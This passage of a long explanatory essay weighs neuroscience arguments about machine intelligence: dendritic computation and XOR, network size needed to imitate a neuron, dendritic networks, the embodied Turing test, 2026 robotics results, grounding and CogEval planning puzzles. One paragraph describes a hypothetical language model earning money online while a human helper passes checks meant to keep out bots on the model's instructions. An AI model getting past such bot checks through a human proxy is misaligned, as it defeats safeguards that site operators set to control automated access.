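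A model's failure to cope with changed conditions would support the theory only if giving the model needs solved the problem and simpler changes did not. The model might fail because its weights are fixed, for example, and continual learning could correct that without giving it needs. A fair test would train two agents with the same design, data and information about their own energy and damage, but low energy or damage would impair sensing, movement or learning in only one of them. Researchers would then change the conditions in ways neither agent had met and set tasks unrelated to survival. The results would support the theory if the vulnerable agent adapted better and extra training or memory did not bring the other up to its level.

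The benchmarks that Kadambi and colleagues propose would show whether a model can regulate its simulated internal state, but not whether doing so makes it better at anything else. In one, a model has to keep a simulated energy level or temperature stable by resting or looking for food, even when this interferes with its assigned task. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to models of this kind.

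## Dendrites and the complexity of the single neuron, from 2020

Damasio thought machines lacked something that comes from the living body, while other researchers looked inside the single neuron for what machines lack. A cortical neuron receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, which seem to do a good deal of computing before any signal reaches the cell body. If one neuron is a small network, a machine built from point neurons might lack much of what makes brains powerful. This argument drew wide attention in 2020, after one team reported a new kind of electrical signal in human dendrites and another measured how large a network it took to imitate a single cell.

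### What dendrites add

A point neuron adds up its inputs the same way wherever they arrive, but in a real neuron their position matters. Each input changes the voltage of the branch it lands on, and the change fades on its way to the cell body, so two branches can have quite different voltages at the same moment. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020) recounts how Christof Koch and others began modelling this in the 1980s. Bartlett Mel and his colleagues later found that dendrites have their own thresholds and produce their own spikes (brief jumps in voltage).

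Some of these local spikes depend on NMDA receptors, which are channels that let current into the cell only if a chemical signal arrives while the voltage around them is already raised. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch therefore strengthen each other. Suppose each active input contributes 1 unit and a branch passes on the sum, except that four active inputs trigger a spike worth 10 units. Four inputs on one branch then send 10 units to the cell body, while two inputs on each of two branches send 4 in total. A point neuron would receive 4 units in both cases.

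Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, reduced this behaviour to a simple formula. They simulated a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the mammalian forebrain, and activated dozens of synapses across its dendrites. They could predict the cell's firing rate by treating it as a network with two layers:

*y = g( Σⱼ cⱼ · s( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ ) )*

The inner sum adds the inputs *xᵢ* on branch *j*. The function *s* is S-shaped, so a branch's response is small when input is weak, rises steeply as input grows, and then levels off. The cell body adds the results from several dozen thin branches, each weighted by *cⱼ*, and *g* turns the total into a firing rate. Experiments on rat cortex soon supported this model. Inputs close together on one branch combined along an S-shaped curve, while inputs on different branches added linearly.

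### A new signal in human neurons

Most of this knowledge came from rodents. For *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues studied slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. They placed one electrode in a neuron's cell body and another in its dendrite, and injected current into the dendrite.

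The dendrites produced calcium-dependent spikes that nobody had described in the cortex of other mammals. These spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as it increased, whereas an ordinary spike stays the same size however strong the stimulus is. On average, a current 39 per cent above the threshold reduced a spike to about 37 per cent of its full size. In one cell, dendritic currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the cell body fire, but weaker and stronger currents did not.

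The effect on a cell's output varied. In 20 of 37 cells the new spikes stayed in the dendrite, and in the other 17 they triggered spikes at the cell body. Of 12 of those 17 cells whose dendrites spiked repeatedly, four fired less as the dendritic current rose.

### The XOR problem

Gidon and colleagues argued that such a dendrite can compute exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in 1969 that a single layer of artificial neurons cannot do this. Many computer scientists blamed the proof for the slump in neural network research that lasted until the 1980s.

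To see why one point neuron fails, suppose it outputs 1 when *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b* is above zero and 0 otherwise. XOR requires four things of its weights:

| *x₁* | *x₂* | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *b ≤ 0* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w₁ + b > 0* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w₂ + b > 0* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0* |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0*. Since *b* is zero or negative, *w₁ + w₂ + b* is at least as large as that sum, so it is also above zero. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works.

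The human dendrite escapes the contradiction because its response rises and then falls. Let *s* be the total input as a multiple of the dendrite's threshold. There is no spike when *s* is below 1, and from there upwards the measurements give a spike of size

*A(s) = e^(−(s − 1)/0.39)*

If each input supplies *s* = 1, either one alone produces a spike of size 1. Together they supply *s* = 2, and the spike shrinks to about 0.08. A cell body that responds only to spikes larger than 0.5 therefore fires for one input but not for both.

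Gidon and colleagues showed this in a computer model, not in a living neuron. They gave the model dendrite the response they had measured and connected two groups of 25 synapses to it. Either group alone triggered a spike, but activating both made the spike much smaller. Adding inhibitory inputs restored the spike, which suggests that inhibition can sometimes make a dendrite more active.

Later simulations suggest that the timing of the inputs is critical. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, used the 2020 model of the calcium spike in three simulated human neurons with different shapes. When inputs arrived at irregular moments, either of two groups of synapses made the cell fire, but both together held its voltage too high for it to produce spikes. This pattern appeared in at least 18 of 20 runs in every condition they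 repeated. It disappeared when all the synapses in a group activated at once, because the voltage dropped again too quickly. The result also depended on the input rate. With 140 synapses, one simulated cell kept firing at 10 inputs a second per synapse but fell silent at 40. Li and colleagues note that experiments on real neurons have yet to confirm the full response.

XOR is a poor way to distinguish brains from machines. The dendrite in the worked example adds up its inputs as a point neuron does, but applies an unusual function to the sum. A programmer could give an artificial unit the same function in a line of code. Three ordinary units can also compute XOR. The first outputs 1 when at least one input is on, the second outputs 1 when both are on, and the third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. Panayiota Poirazi, who worked on both the 2003 and the 2020 models, already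 knew that a neuron could compute XOR with two ordinary dendrites. She asked in Quanta Magazine why the brain would "go to all the trouble" of having more complicated ones.

### How large a network imitates one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network had to be to imitate it. They fed random inputs to an existing simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They then trained a network by backpropagation to predict, from the same inputs, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

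| Simulated cell | Smallest network they found that fitted well | Spike score | Variation in voltage explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell that only adds up inputs and fires at a threshold | One hidden unit | 0.997 | Not given |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units | 0.991 | 95.0% |
| Full pyramidal cell | Seven layers of 128 units | 0.991 | 94.6% |

The spike score is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Even a network with a very high score could predict many false spikes, because a neuron is silent in most milliseconds. If the network predicted a spike in 1 per cent of those silent milliseconds, it would add about ten false spikes a second.

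Most of the depth came from the NMDA receptors, because one layer could replace seven once the team removed the receptors. But a single branch with nine NMDA synapses needed only four hidden units, so it took many branches together to make the cell so hard to imitate. Quanta Magazine gives the depth needed for one neuron as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the brain research centre in Jerusalem where the three worked, gives the size as about 600 to 900 point neurons. The upper figure is close to the 896 units in seven layers of 128.

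Beniaguev and colleagues described the network size they found as an upper bound, because a smaller network might do equally well but training might fail to find it, and they tried only two kinds of design. Idan Segev wanted to use the measure to compare cells. He told Medical Xpress (2021) that if one neuron needed seven layers and another nine, researchers could compare the processing power of a mouse's neuron with a human's.

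A neuron that takes 900 units to imitate is less capable than a trained network of 900 units. According to the team, learning changes only the first layer, which corresponds to the synapses, and the cell's biology fixes the other layers. Backpropagation can adjust every weight in an artificial network to suit the task. The inputs were also random, so the experiment measured everything the simulated cell could do with them, including responses that may be useless to an animal. Imitating all of these responses may take much more computation than imitating only the useful ones. ELSC leaves open which of them the brain uses.

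### Does this limit AI?

In the Jerusalem experiment, networks of simple artificial units closely reproduced the behaviour of a simulated neuron. If a network of such units can reproduce one neuron, then enough of them could in principle reproduce many. This undermines any argument that simple units can never produce the same intelligence as the brain because its neurons are more complicated.

A copy of the human brain could still need roughly 77 trillion units, at 900 for each of its about 86 billion neurons. This estimate is probably too high, because many neurons are simpler than the pyramidal cell. Albert Gidon told Quanta Magazine that other parts of the brain contain plenty of small, point-like ones. More importantly, the figure applies only to copying a brain cell by cell, and AlphaZero mastered chess without copying any player's neurons.

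Few of the researchers who study dendrites have claimed that point neurons limit how intelligent a network can become. The closest statement from 2020 came from Marcus, who said of the human dendrite result that the whole effort to get "smart cognition out of dumb neurons" might be wrong. He did not name a task at which such an effort would fail. Language models consist largely of the units he called dumb, so their success counts against his suspicion unless "smart cognition" means something they have not achieved.

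Srikanth Ramaswamy made a stronger claim to Quanta Magazine, that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain does and that adding biological detail would play a huge role in making this possible. If he meant that networks cannot solve problems that require reasoning, he was wrong, because they solve such problems on written tests. He may have meant that they solve them by a different process from ours, which may well be true but need not stop them from reaching general intelligence.

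Researchers who worked on dendrites mostly described their benefits. Poirazi told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that a deep network inside a neuron would be more powerful for learning difficult problems and might help the brain save energy. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in Human Layer 2/3 Neurons*, her laboratory's account on dendrites.gr of the human dendrite paper, suggests that this extra processing power may underlie human intellect, but makes no prediction about machines. Beniaguev and colleagues hoped that AI could borrow the layout of cortical circuits. *Dendritic Computing*, by Acharya, Basu and colleagues, proposed dendrites as a route to more powerful and efficient machine learning. In September 2026, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Smarter wiring*, which covered a seminar by Poirazi, still emphasized efficiency.

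### Learning in separate branches

Efficiency is a better argument for dendrites than their ability to compute XOR, because it concerns how much a system can learn with a given number of connections. Dendrites might also help with catastrophic forgetting if different branches of a cell can hold different memories.

Recordings from mice offer some support. The Transmitter reports that when experimenters moved a reward, the dendrites near the cell body adjusted faster than the distant ones. In a completely new environment, the distant dendrites learned the new places before the cell body did. Poirazi thinks this separation may let a cell adapt quickly without losing what it learned before. Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, a neuroscientist at Cornell University who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that "a neuron itself is already a neural network". In the same article, the neuroscientist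 Attila Losonczy suspected that branching dendrites might give the brain more computational power than extra neurons acting as single processors would. If he is right, replacing dendrites with more point neurons would be inefficient but still possible.

### Artificial networks with dendrites

In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) tested the efficiency claim on images. Their network has a layer of "dendrites" followed by a layer of "cell bodies". Each dendrite receives only 16 pixels and connects to a single cell body. In the most efficient version, all 16 pixels come from one small patch of the image.

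This removes most of the weights. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Connecting all of them to 512 units, and those units to 256 more, takes 532,480 weights. With 512 dendrites and 256 cell bodies it takes 512 × 16 + 512 = 8,704, about 61 times fewer. (Both counts leave out the output layer and the constants *b*.)

Chavlis and Poirazi trained networks of many sizes by backpropagation and compared the best results. For the last row of the table, they ran a separate test, training the networks on one type of clothing at a time and going through the whole set 50 times.

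| Task | Ordinary network | Dendritic network with local patches |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Pictures of clothing | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Japanese characters | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Letters and digits in 47 classes | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Clothing, one type at a time | 28.5% | 59.7% |

The gains in accuracy were mostly small, but across the first five tasks, networks whose dendrites sampled only part of the image matched the best ordinary network with ten to a thousand times fewer weights. They were also less prone to overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training images that do not apply to new ones. When the researchers added noise to the clothing pictures, the dendritic networks lost accuracy more slowly than the ordinary ones.

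The comparison overstates the dendrites' advantage, however, because the ordinary networks were fully connected, a design that handles photographs poorly. By contrast, the ordinary network in the genomic bottleneck experiments correctly classified 89 per cent of colour photographs in ten categories. Engineers have long used local patches in convolutional networks. When Chavlis and Poirazi restricted the ordinary networks' inputs or removed connections at random, the dendritic networks' advantage shrank but did not disappear. Part of the benefit therefore came from fewer connections and local inputs, which do not require a tree-like structure.

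Each dendrite in these networks is itself a point neuron, so the design is an ordinary network with most of its connections missing. The experiment supports the mild claim that brains contain useful ideas for AI, but it does so using the point neurons that critics considered inadequate.

Having fewer weights did not reduce the computation in each training step, either. Standard software also calculates changes for the missing connections and then cancels them, which adds work. Chavlis and Poirazi thought custom code could avoid this. They also reviewed earlier dendritic networks, including one that improved continual learning, and complained that these networks gave up biological realism, needed a very large number of weights or handled only very simple tasks.

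Their hardest photographs measured 32 by 32 pixels, a far smaller scale than that of a language model. They suggested replacing the fully connected layers in transformers with dendritic ones but did not try it. The fully connected layers hold a large share of a language model's weights, so even a tenfold saving would be valuable, though it may be harder to achieve there than with small pictures. A network that sorts clothing into ten types can lose many weights and still have enough for the task, but a language model also uses its weights to store facts, so one with far fewer weights might store fewer facts.

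## Animal sensorimotor skill as the core of intelligence, from 2022

Zador and colleagues argued in 2022 that brains evolved mainly to sense the world and move a body through it. They held that the basic ingredients of intelligence, such as flexibility and the ability to generalise from a few observations, already exist in the circuits that animals use to perceive and act. They concluded that researchers pursuing general intelligence should start with the abilities of animals and leave abstract reasoning for later.

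### The embodied Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Zador and colleagues thought language models had made substantial progress towards passing it, but they attributed this partly to how easily people see a mind behind fluent text. They also proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal, robotic or simulated, passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from that of the living animal. The test varies by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

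The signatories noted that programs could already beat anyone at chess, but no system could effectively walk to a shelf, fetch the chess set, lay out the pieces and move them during a game. A self-driving car whose training included crates falling off trucks might still treat an empty plastic bag as something to avoid at all costs. To close this gap, they suggested building systems that match the abilities of worms and flies, then fish and rodents, and eventually primates, and judging them against detailed recordings of real animals.

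They also repeated Zador's 2019 forecast that human abilities would follow fairly easily from animal ones. Matching animals would be most of the work, and the step from there to human-level intelligence would be "considerably smaller". Once a system could faithfully reproduce one species, adapting it to others, even humans, might be straightforward.

In other respects the paper is milder than Zador's 2019 claim that only a brain-like machine could succeed. The joint paper calls it "quite likely" that AI needs new inspiration from natural intelligence. Its signatories included AI researchers such as Bengio, LeCun and DeepMind's Matthew Botvinick, some of whom might not have signed Zador's stronger claim.

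The test suits biology better than it suits AGI. A robot that built better dams than any beaver would fail because a judge could tell it from the animal, while a perfect artificial beaver would pass without being able to do arithmetic. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) object instead that two systems can behave identically but work differently inside. They would also compare a model's internal activity with recordings from brains. To pass, the model must differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. They report that models of some visual areas reach about 90 per cent of the agreement found between individual animals, while models of one frontal area in monkeys fall far short. The internal comparison matters for explaining brains, but a machine could have general intelligence and fail both versions of the test.

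### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's robots

The argument about order goes back to two roboticists. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He explained this difference, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought, in the passage that Zador and colleagues quote, is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old".

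Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a similar lesson in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). Evolution took far longer to produce creatures that could move and react than to get from there to language and expert knowledge, so he inferred that the later abilities must be fairly simple once the earlier ones exist. He built his robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, without a central model of the world. Ma and Narayanan's *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) summarises his view as being that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that everything else serves to make it tractable.

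The time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer, because engineers can use resources that evolution lacked, such as a large body of written text. Moravec's observation also seems to conflict with the sequence that Zador and colleagues took from him. If reasoning is easy for computers and movement is hard, one would expect machines to reason first. The paper avoids this conclusion because Moravec also believed that abstract thought works only with the support of much older sensorimotor knowledge. On this view, a machine without that support might play chess but should not be able to reason broadly.

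### Reasoning arrived first

By 2026 machines without animal skills could reason over a wide range of subjects. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed people at competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions. On Terminal-Bench, which tests practical computer tasks, the success rate rose from 20 per cent in 2025 to 77.3 per cent. The same summary reports that robots succeed at 12 per cent of household tasks. Developers built the leading models without first building an artificial mouse, which contradicts the predicted sequence.

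A defender could make a weaker claim, that movement is most of the total work, whatever order people do it in. Models are better at mathematics than robots are at housework, which fits that claim well. Zador and colleagues were right that movement is hard, and right to say so when public attention was on language. But the weaker claim gives no reason to start with animals, because it no longer makes their skills a foundation for reasoning.

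The 12 per cent figure is out of date and did not come from tests of physical robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as success at "real household tasks", but eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces it to BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of realistic chores in which the top team completed 12.4 per cent of tasks.

### How well robots do household work

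Many of the robots in these tests run on vision-language-action models, which plan a short series of movements from camera images and an instruction. The robot carries out part of the plan, and the model then plans again from new images. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes a system that plans 50 control steps at a time, executes at most 32 and discards the rest.

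The best independent figures come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest based on BEHAVIOR-1K in which organisers run each team's system on test cases the team has not seen. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second in 2026, which completed 41.2 per cent of its attempts at 100 chores. That was more than three times the best success rate of 2025, when the contest had only 50 chores and allowed robots twice the time a person took, rather than one and a half times. The chores were slightly shorter on average in 2026, but that hardly accounts for the improvement.

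However, the team had trained its system on 200 human demonstrations of each chore, about 1,950 hours in all, and tested it on new instances of the same chores. Success is much rarer when the task itself is new. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, an earlier model from the company Physical Intelligence, on simulated tasks absent from its training and found an average success rate of 24 per cent. The model failed at turning on an oven and closing a laptop. Among tasks it had trained on, it took meat off a grill every time but never placed cups on a holder.

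Long chores are difficult partly because errors multiply. If a chore has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the whole chore only 36 per cent of the time:

*0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36*

This assumes that errors are independent and that the robot cannot recover from them. Recovery can help a great deal. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a real robot's developers tested how it recovered from failures at two steps with the filter while making filter coffee. When it just tried again, it succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. With an added module that took account of the failed attempt, it succeeded in 94 and 82. These are the developers' own measurements.

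Zador said in 2019 that no machine could load a dishwasher. In January 2026 the company Figure released a demonstration in which a humanoid robot unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes away, reloaded it and started it again. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reports that this took four minutes and 61 actions without human help. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, one network connected all the robot's sensors to its motors, and a controller trained on human motion and in simulation replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. If Figure's account is accurate, a robot controlled by learned networks of the general kind Zador doubted has done a task he said no machine could do.

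Figure's demonstration does not show that robots can load dishwashers reliably. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, judged it the most complete demonstration of the task. But the robot handled only larger items, not forks and knives, and Figure had not shown that it could work in a different kitchen. The review gives no success rate for loading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home. It rates tidying a bedroom and folding basic laundry as further along than cleaning a kitchen, because Physical Intelligence has presented evidence that its robots can do both in new homes. In warehouses, where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit the robots, they pick and place objects with over 99 per cent reliability.

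Figure later published results from 30 homes that had supplied no training data, where its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a similar model without pretraining on human behaviour. Nobody outside the company has reviewed these results. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that the robots had already practised the same three tasks elsewhere.

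Robots are still weak at fine work with their hands. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives some of the company's own results, taken from its chart. With a five-fingered hand, the system screwed in a light bulb in 36 per cent of attempts and sealed a plastic bag in 40 per cent. It succeeded at precise insertion in 89.6 per cent of attempts with a two-fingered gripper. DeepMind's head of robotics, Parada (2026), acknowledges in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that precision and speed still have to improve.

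Robots that do backflips can give a misleading impression of how close robots are to animal sensorimotor skill. Kanishka Rao, an engineer at DeepMind, told Rogers in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots* that a backflip requires a robot to understand its own body, whereas scrambling eggs requires it to understand the world. Many animals have both kinds of understanding. The claim by Zador and colleagues that no system was close to passing the embodied Turing test still holds, at least for a whole animal.

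### From language to movement

Progress in robotics has partly reversed the predicted order, since developers now use models trained on text and images to improve robots. Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 without some of its usual data. Without captioned pictures and other material from the web, the robot followed instructions just as well in familiar conditions, but in unfamiliar ones the rate at which it followed them fell from 94 to 80 per cent. Leaving out data from other robots in many different places cut that rate to 33 per cent, so experience of movement mattered more than web data.

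General-purpose models can also direct a robot. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated robots follow instructions or just repeat a habit. They restored a scene to the same starting state several times and named a different object each time. A robot passed only if it went for the right object every time, so one that always reached for the same object would never pass. Choosing at random would have passed in 16 per cent of scenes. Ten trained robot controllers passed in 3.9 per cent, although they had the physical skills the tasks required. An agent built on GPT-6, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, passed in 88 per cent.

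Two other controllers trained on the same data did follow instructions about colour, so trained controllers don't have to act out of habit. Li and colleagues also combined the approaches by letting an agent choose the object and a trained controller carry out the movement, which partly solved the problem.

A system that used GPT-6 Astra with notes prepared from human demonstrations completed 37 per cent of the 2026 BEHAVIOR tasks, which are whole chores. According to He and colleagues, its developers attempted each task only once, and preparation and execution together took an average of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task.

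These models struggle with small movements. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes a task in which a simulated robot has to insert a plug. Four models turned the plug to an acceptable angle but left it 12 to 16 centimetres from its target, when the task allows an error of half a centimetre. They could work out what to do but couldn't do it precisely, the combination Moravec described in 1988.

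Robots' gains so far have come largely from more data, pretraining and better ways of recovering from mistakes, so they may not need anything from the brain to acquire that precision. Enormous quantities of text existed before anyone trained a language model, while somebody has to record every hour of robot demonstrations. A shortage of data would explain much of the lag even if no principle is missing, although it would not explain why young animals need so little practice.

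### The virtual rodent and the virtual fly

Two projects have attempted parts of the embodied Turing test in simulation. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, built a simulated rat with a realistic skeleton. The team included Botvinick and Bence Ölveczky, who had both signed the 2022 paper. They recorded real rats' movements and used reinforcement learning to train a network to make the simulated body copy them. The network received the path the body should follow and had to compute the forces that would produce it.

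The team then compared the network with neurons in two brain regions that control movement in rats. The network's internal activity predicted that of the neurons better than any measurement of the rats' movements did. The virtual rodent therefore did fairly well by the standard that Feather and colleagues later proposed, though its developers trained it only to copy movements.

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) did something similar for an insect in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. They built a detailed model of a fruit fly's body, simulated the forces of air on its wings, and trained networks to make it walk and fly along paths recorded from real flies. The simulated fly could also use vision to steer over uneven ground.

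Both are partial attempts because the networks learned how to move but hardly had to decide what to do. A real rat also looks for food, avoids cats and remembers where it has been, and a full test would have to cover all of that over long periods. Both teams used artificial networks and reinforcement learning, and did not try to copy the wiring of a rat or a fly. If these methods eventually produce a convincing artificial rat, a network quite unlike a rat's brain will have passed the neuroscientists' own test.

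### Hawkins and the Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins, another signatory, had put movement at the centre of intelligence in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He proposed that the neocortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns models of whole objects. A column that receives input from a fingertip learns a cup by tracking where the finger is on the cup and what it feels there as it moves from the rim to the handle. Other columns receive touch or visual input from different parts of the cup and form their own guesses, and a kind of vote among all the columns settles what the object is.

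Hawkins concluded that the AI of the time was not really intelligent. He argued that an intelligent machine would have to learn continuously, learn through movement, keep many models of the same thing and store its knowledge in reference frames, which record where things are in relation to one another. Typical language models meet few of these conditions. As in *On Intelligence*, Hawkins named no task that machines that don't meet them would fail, so this claim is also untestable as stated.

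The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of his company Numenta, has tried to show that such a machine works. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested its first system, Monty, in *Thousand-Brains Systems*. Monty moves a simulated sensor over household objects to identify each object and its orientation. It learned new objects quickly without losing old ones, and several modules voting together reached an answer sooner than one alone. It also needed much less computation for learning than the conventional networks it was compared with.

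These are useful properties, and language models still lack resistance to catastrophic forgetting when developers train them further. But recognising cups and tools is a narrow task, and the team describes Monty as at an early stage. Its results support the mild claim that the brain contains useful ideas for AI. They do not yet indicate that the design would reach general intelligence, or that other designs would not.

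### Grounding without a body

Some critics think that a machine needs a body to know what its words mean. Ma and Narayanan distinguish grounding, in which symbols get consistent meanings from something outside themselves, from embodiment, which is presence in physical space. A body provides grounding, but they think other things can too. For example, when a language model writes and runs a program, the program works or crashes regardless of what the model predicted, so the result ties the model's symbols to something it doesn't control.

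Ma and Narayanan define intelligence by four properties and ask what each requires. Motivation needs grounding, because something outside the symbols has to make one state better than another. Prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models learned to predict text from text alone. Understanding causes requires an agent to act and observe what changes, and learning from experience requires feedback on the results, but a digital environment is enough for both. They treat an animal's struggle to survive, which Damasio considers essential, as just one very demanding goal.

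To illustrate, they imagine a language model on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It finds customers online, sells small programs and data processing, and shifts its effort to whatever pays best. A human helper transfers money and passes checks designed to keep out bots, but only on the model's instructions. The example is plausible, but the model does rely on a human body at times, even though the helper contributes no ideas.

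Their weakest argument is about physical intuition. They accept that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That follows from their definition, but AGI has to cover roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people do. Judging whether a ladder is safe or planning how to get a sofa up a staircase is cognitive work, even if someone else does the lifting. A better reply is that machines can acquire a good deal of physical knowledge without bodies, as GPT-4's answer about spaghetti shoelaces suggests.

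Zador's essay in The Transmitter, about stalking antelopes and spinning webs, continues the case for embodiment. He could be right that no machine can hunt an antelope, and Ma and Narayanan could still be right that a machine might not need a body to think. The two views would conflict only if Zador held that a machine without such skills must also fail at some purely cognitive task. He used to rely on fluent language as his example of such a task, but language models can now produce it.

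Ma and Narayanan concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build. Mathematics and programming turned out not to need one. Proof checkers and compilers already give consistent feedback using very few resources, whereas a robot has to break eggs to learn how hard to grip them.

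## Cognitive maps, the prefrontal cortex and planning, from 2023

The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in the 1940s that rats work out where to go using a cognitive map, an internal model of how places connect. Rats that had explored a maze with no food in it quickly found the shortest route once food appeared. They could also take a shortcut when one opened, or a detour when their usual path was blocked. These results were hard to explain under the prevailing view that animals learn only through reward.

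Later researchers found cells that might hold such a map. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in a particular spot. Grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern, which gives the brain something like a coordinate system. The discoverers of both cell types won the Nobel Prize in 2014. Neuroscientists now apply the idea of a map to other kinds of relationship, such as who knows whom.

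Choosing a route takes planning as well as a map. Neuroscientists think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, does much of this planning by setting intermediate goals, predicting where each step leads and noticing mistakes. From 2023, some of them argued that language models lacked both cognitive maps and the ability to plan.

### A reward that moves

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, turned experiments of this kind into written puzzles. Ida Momennejad is a cognitive neuroscientist at Microsoft Research. One of the team's puzzles describes six rooms and a lobby:

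*lobby → room 1 → room 3 → room 5 ($10)*

*lobby → room 2 → room 4 → room 6 ($50)*

The best first move is to enter room 2. The player is then placed in room 3, walks on to room 5 and finds $100. Room 6 still holds $50. Back in the lobby, the player should now choose room 1, even though they have never walked from there to the $100.

Suppose a learner keeps no map and only remembers what each choice has earned. It has stored a value of 10 for choosing room 1 from the lobby and 50 for choosing room 2. Finding the $100 raises the stored value of going from room 3 to room 5, but the lobby values don't change, because the learner did not pass through the lobby. When it starts from the lobby again, it picks room 2 and gets $50.

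A learner with a map can work backwards from the rewards. If *V* is the most money it can reach from a room, then

*V(1) = V(3) = V(5) = 100*  and  *V(2) = V(4) = V(6) = 50*

so it picks room 1. (Hippocampal replay could help here by going over the earlier journey and updating the lobby values before the next choice.) In another version of the puzzle the money stays where it was, but the door from room 3 now leads to room 6 and the door from room 4 leads to room 5. Room 1 again becomes the right choice.

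### What CogEval found

Momennejad and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4, on puzzles with six layouts. Some puzzles were about rooms, and others with the same structure were about people or objects. The team gave each puzzle to OpenAI's models 30 times at each setting, since a model's answers vary. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Puzzle | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
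| Goal one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Goal two steps away | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Goal three steps away | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Reward changes, new path needed | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Reward changes, new policy needed | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

(A policy is a rule for what to do in every room.)

The models did worst on layouts made of tight clusters with few links between them. They invented connections, took unnecessarily long routes or went round in circles. When GPT-4 had to find the shortest path into a neighbouring cluster, it failed all 30 times at its least random setting and succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time at the others. The models could correctly list which rooms were connected, but they could not reliably combine those connections into a route.

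Models often did worse on a layout of 15 places than on one of 16 with better links between its clusters, so size alone did not explain the failures. Momennejad and colleagues suspected that the models succeeded on small layouts because the text already contained every route. In the six-room puzzle, for instance, a model only has to change one number in a path given in the text.

The study did not compare the models with people. The volunteers in the original experiments watched videos or sequences of images and learned the layout gradually, so nobody can tell from these scores how well a person would do with the same page of text.

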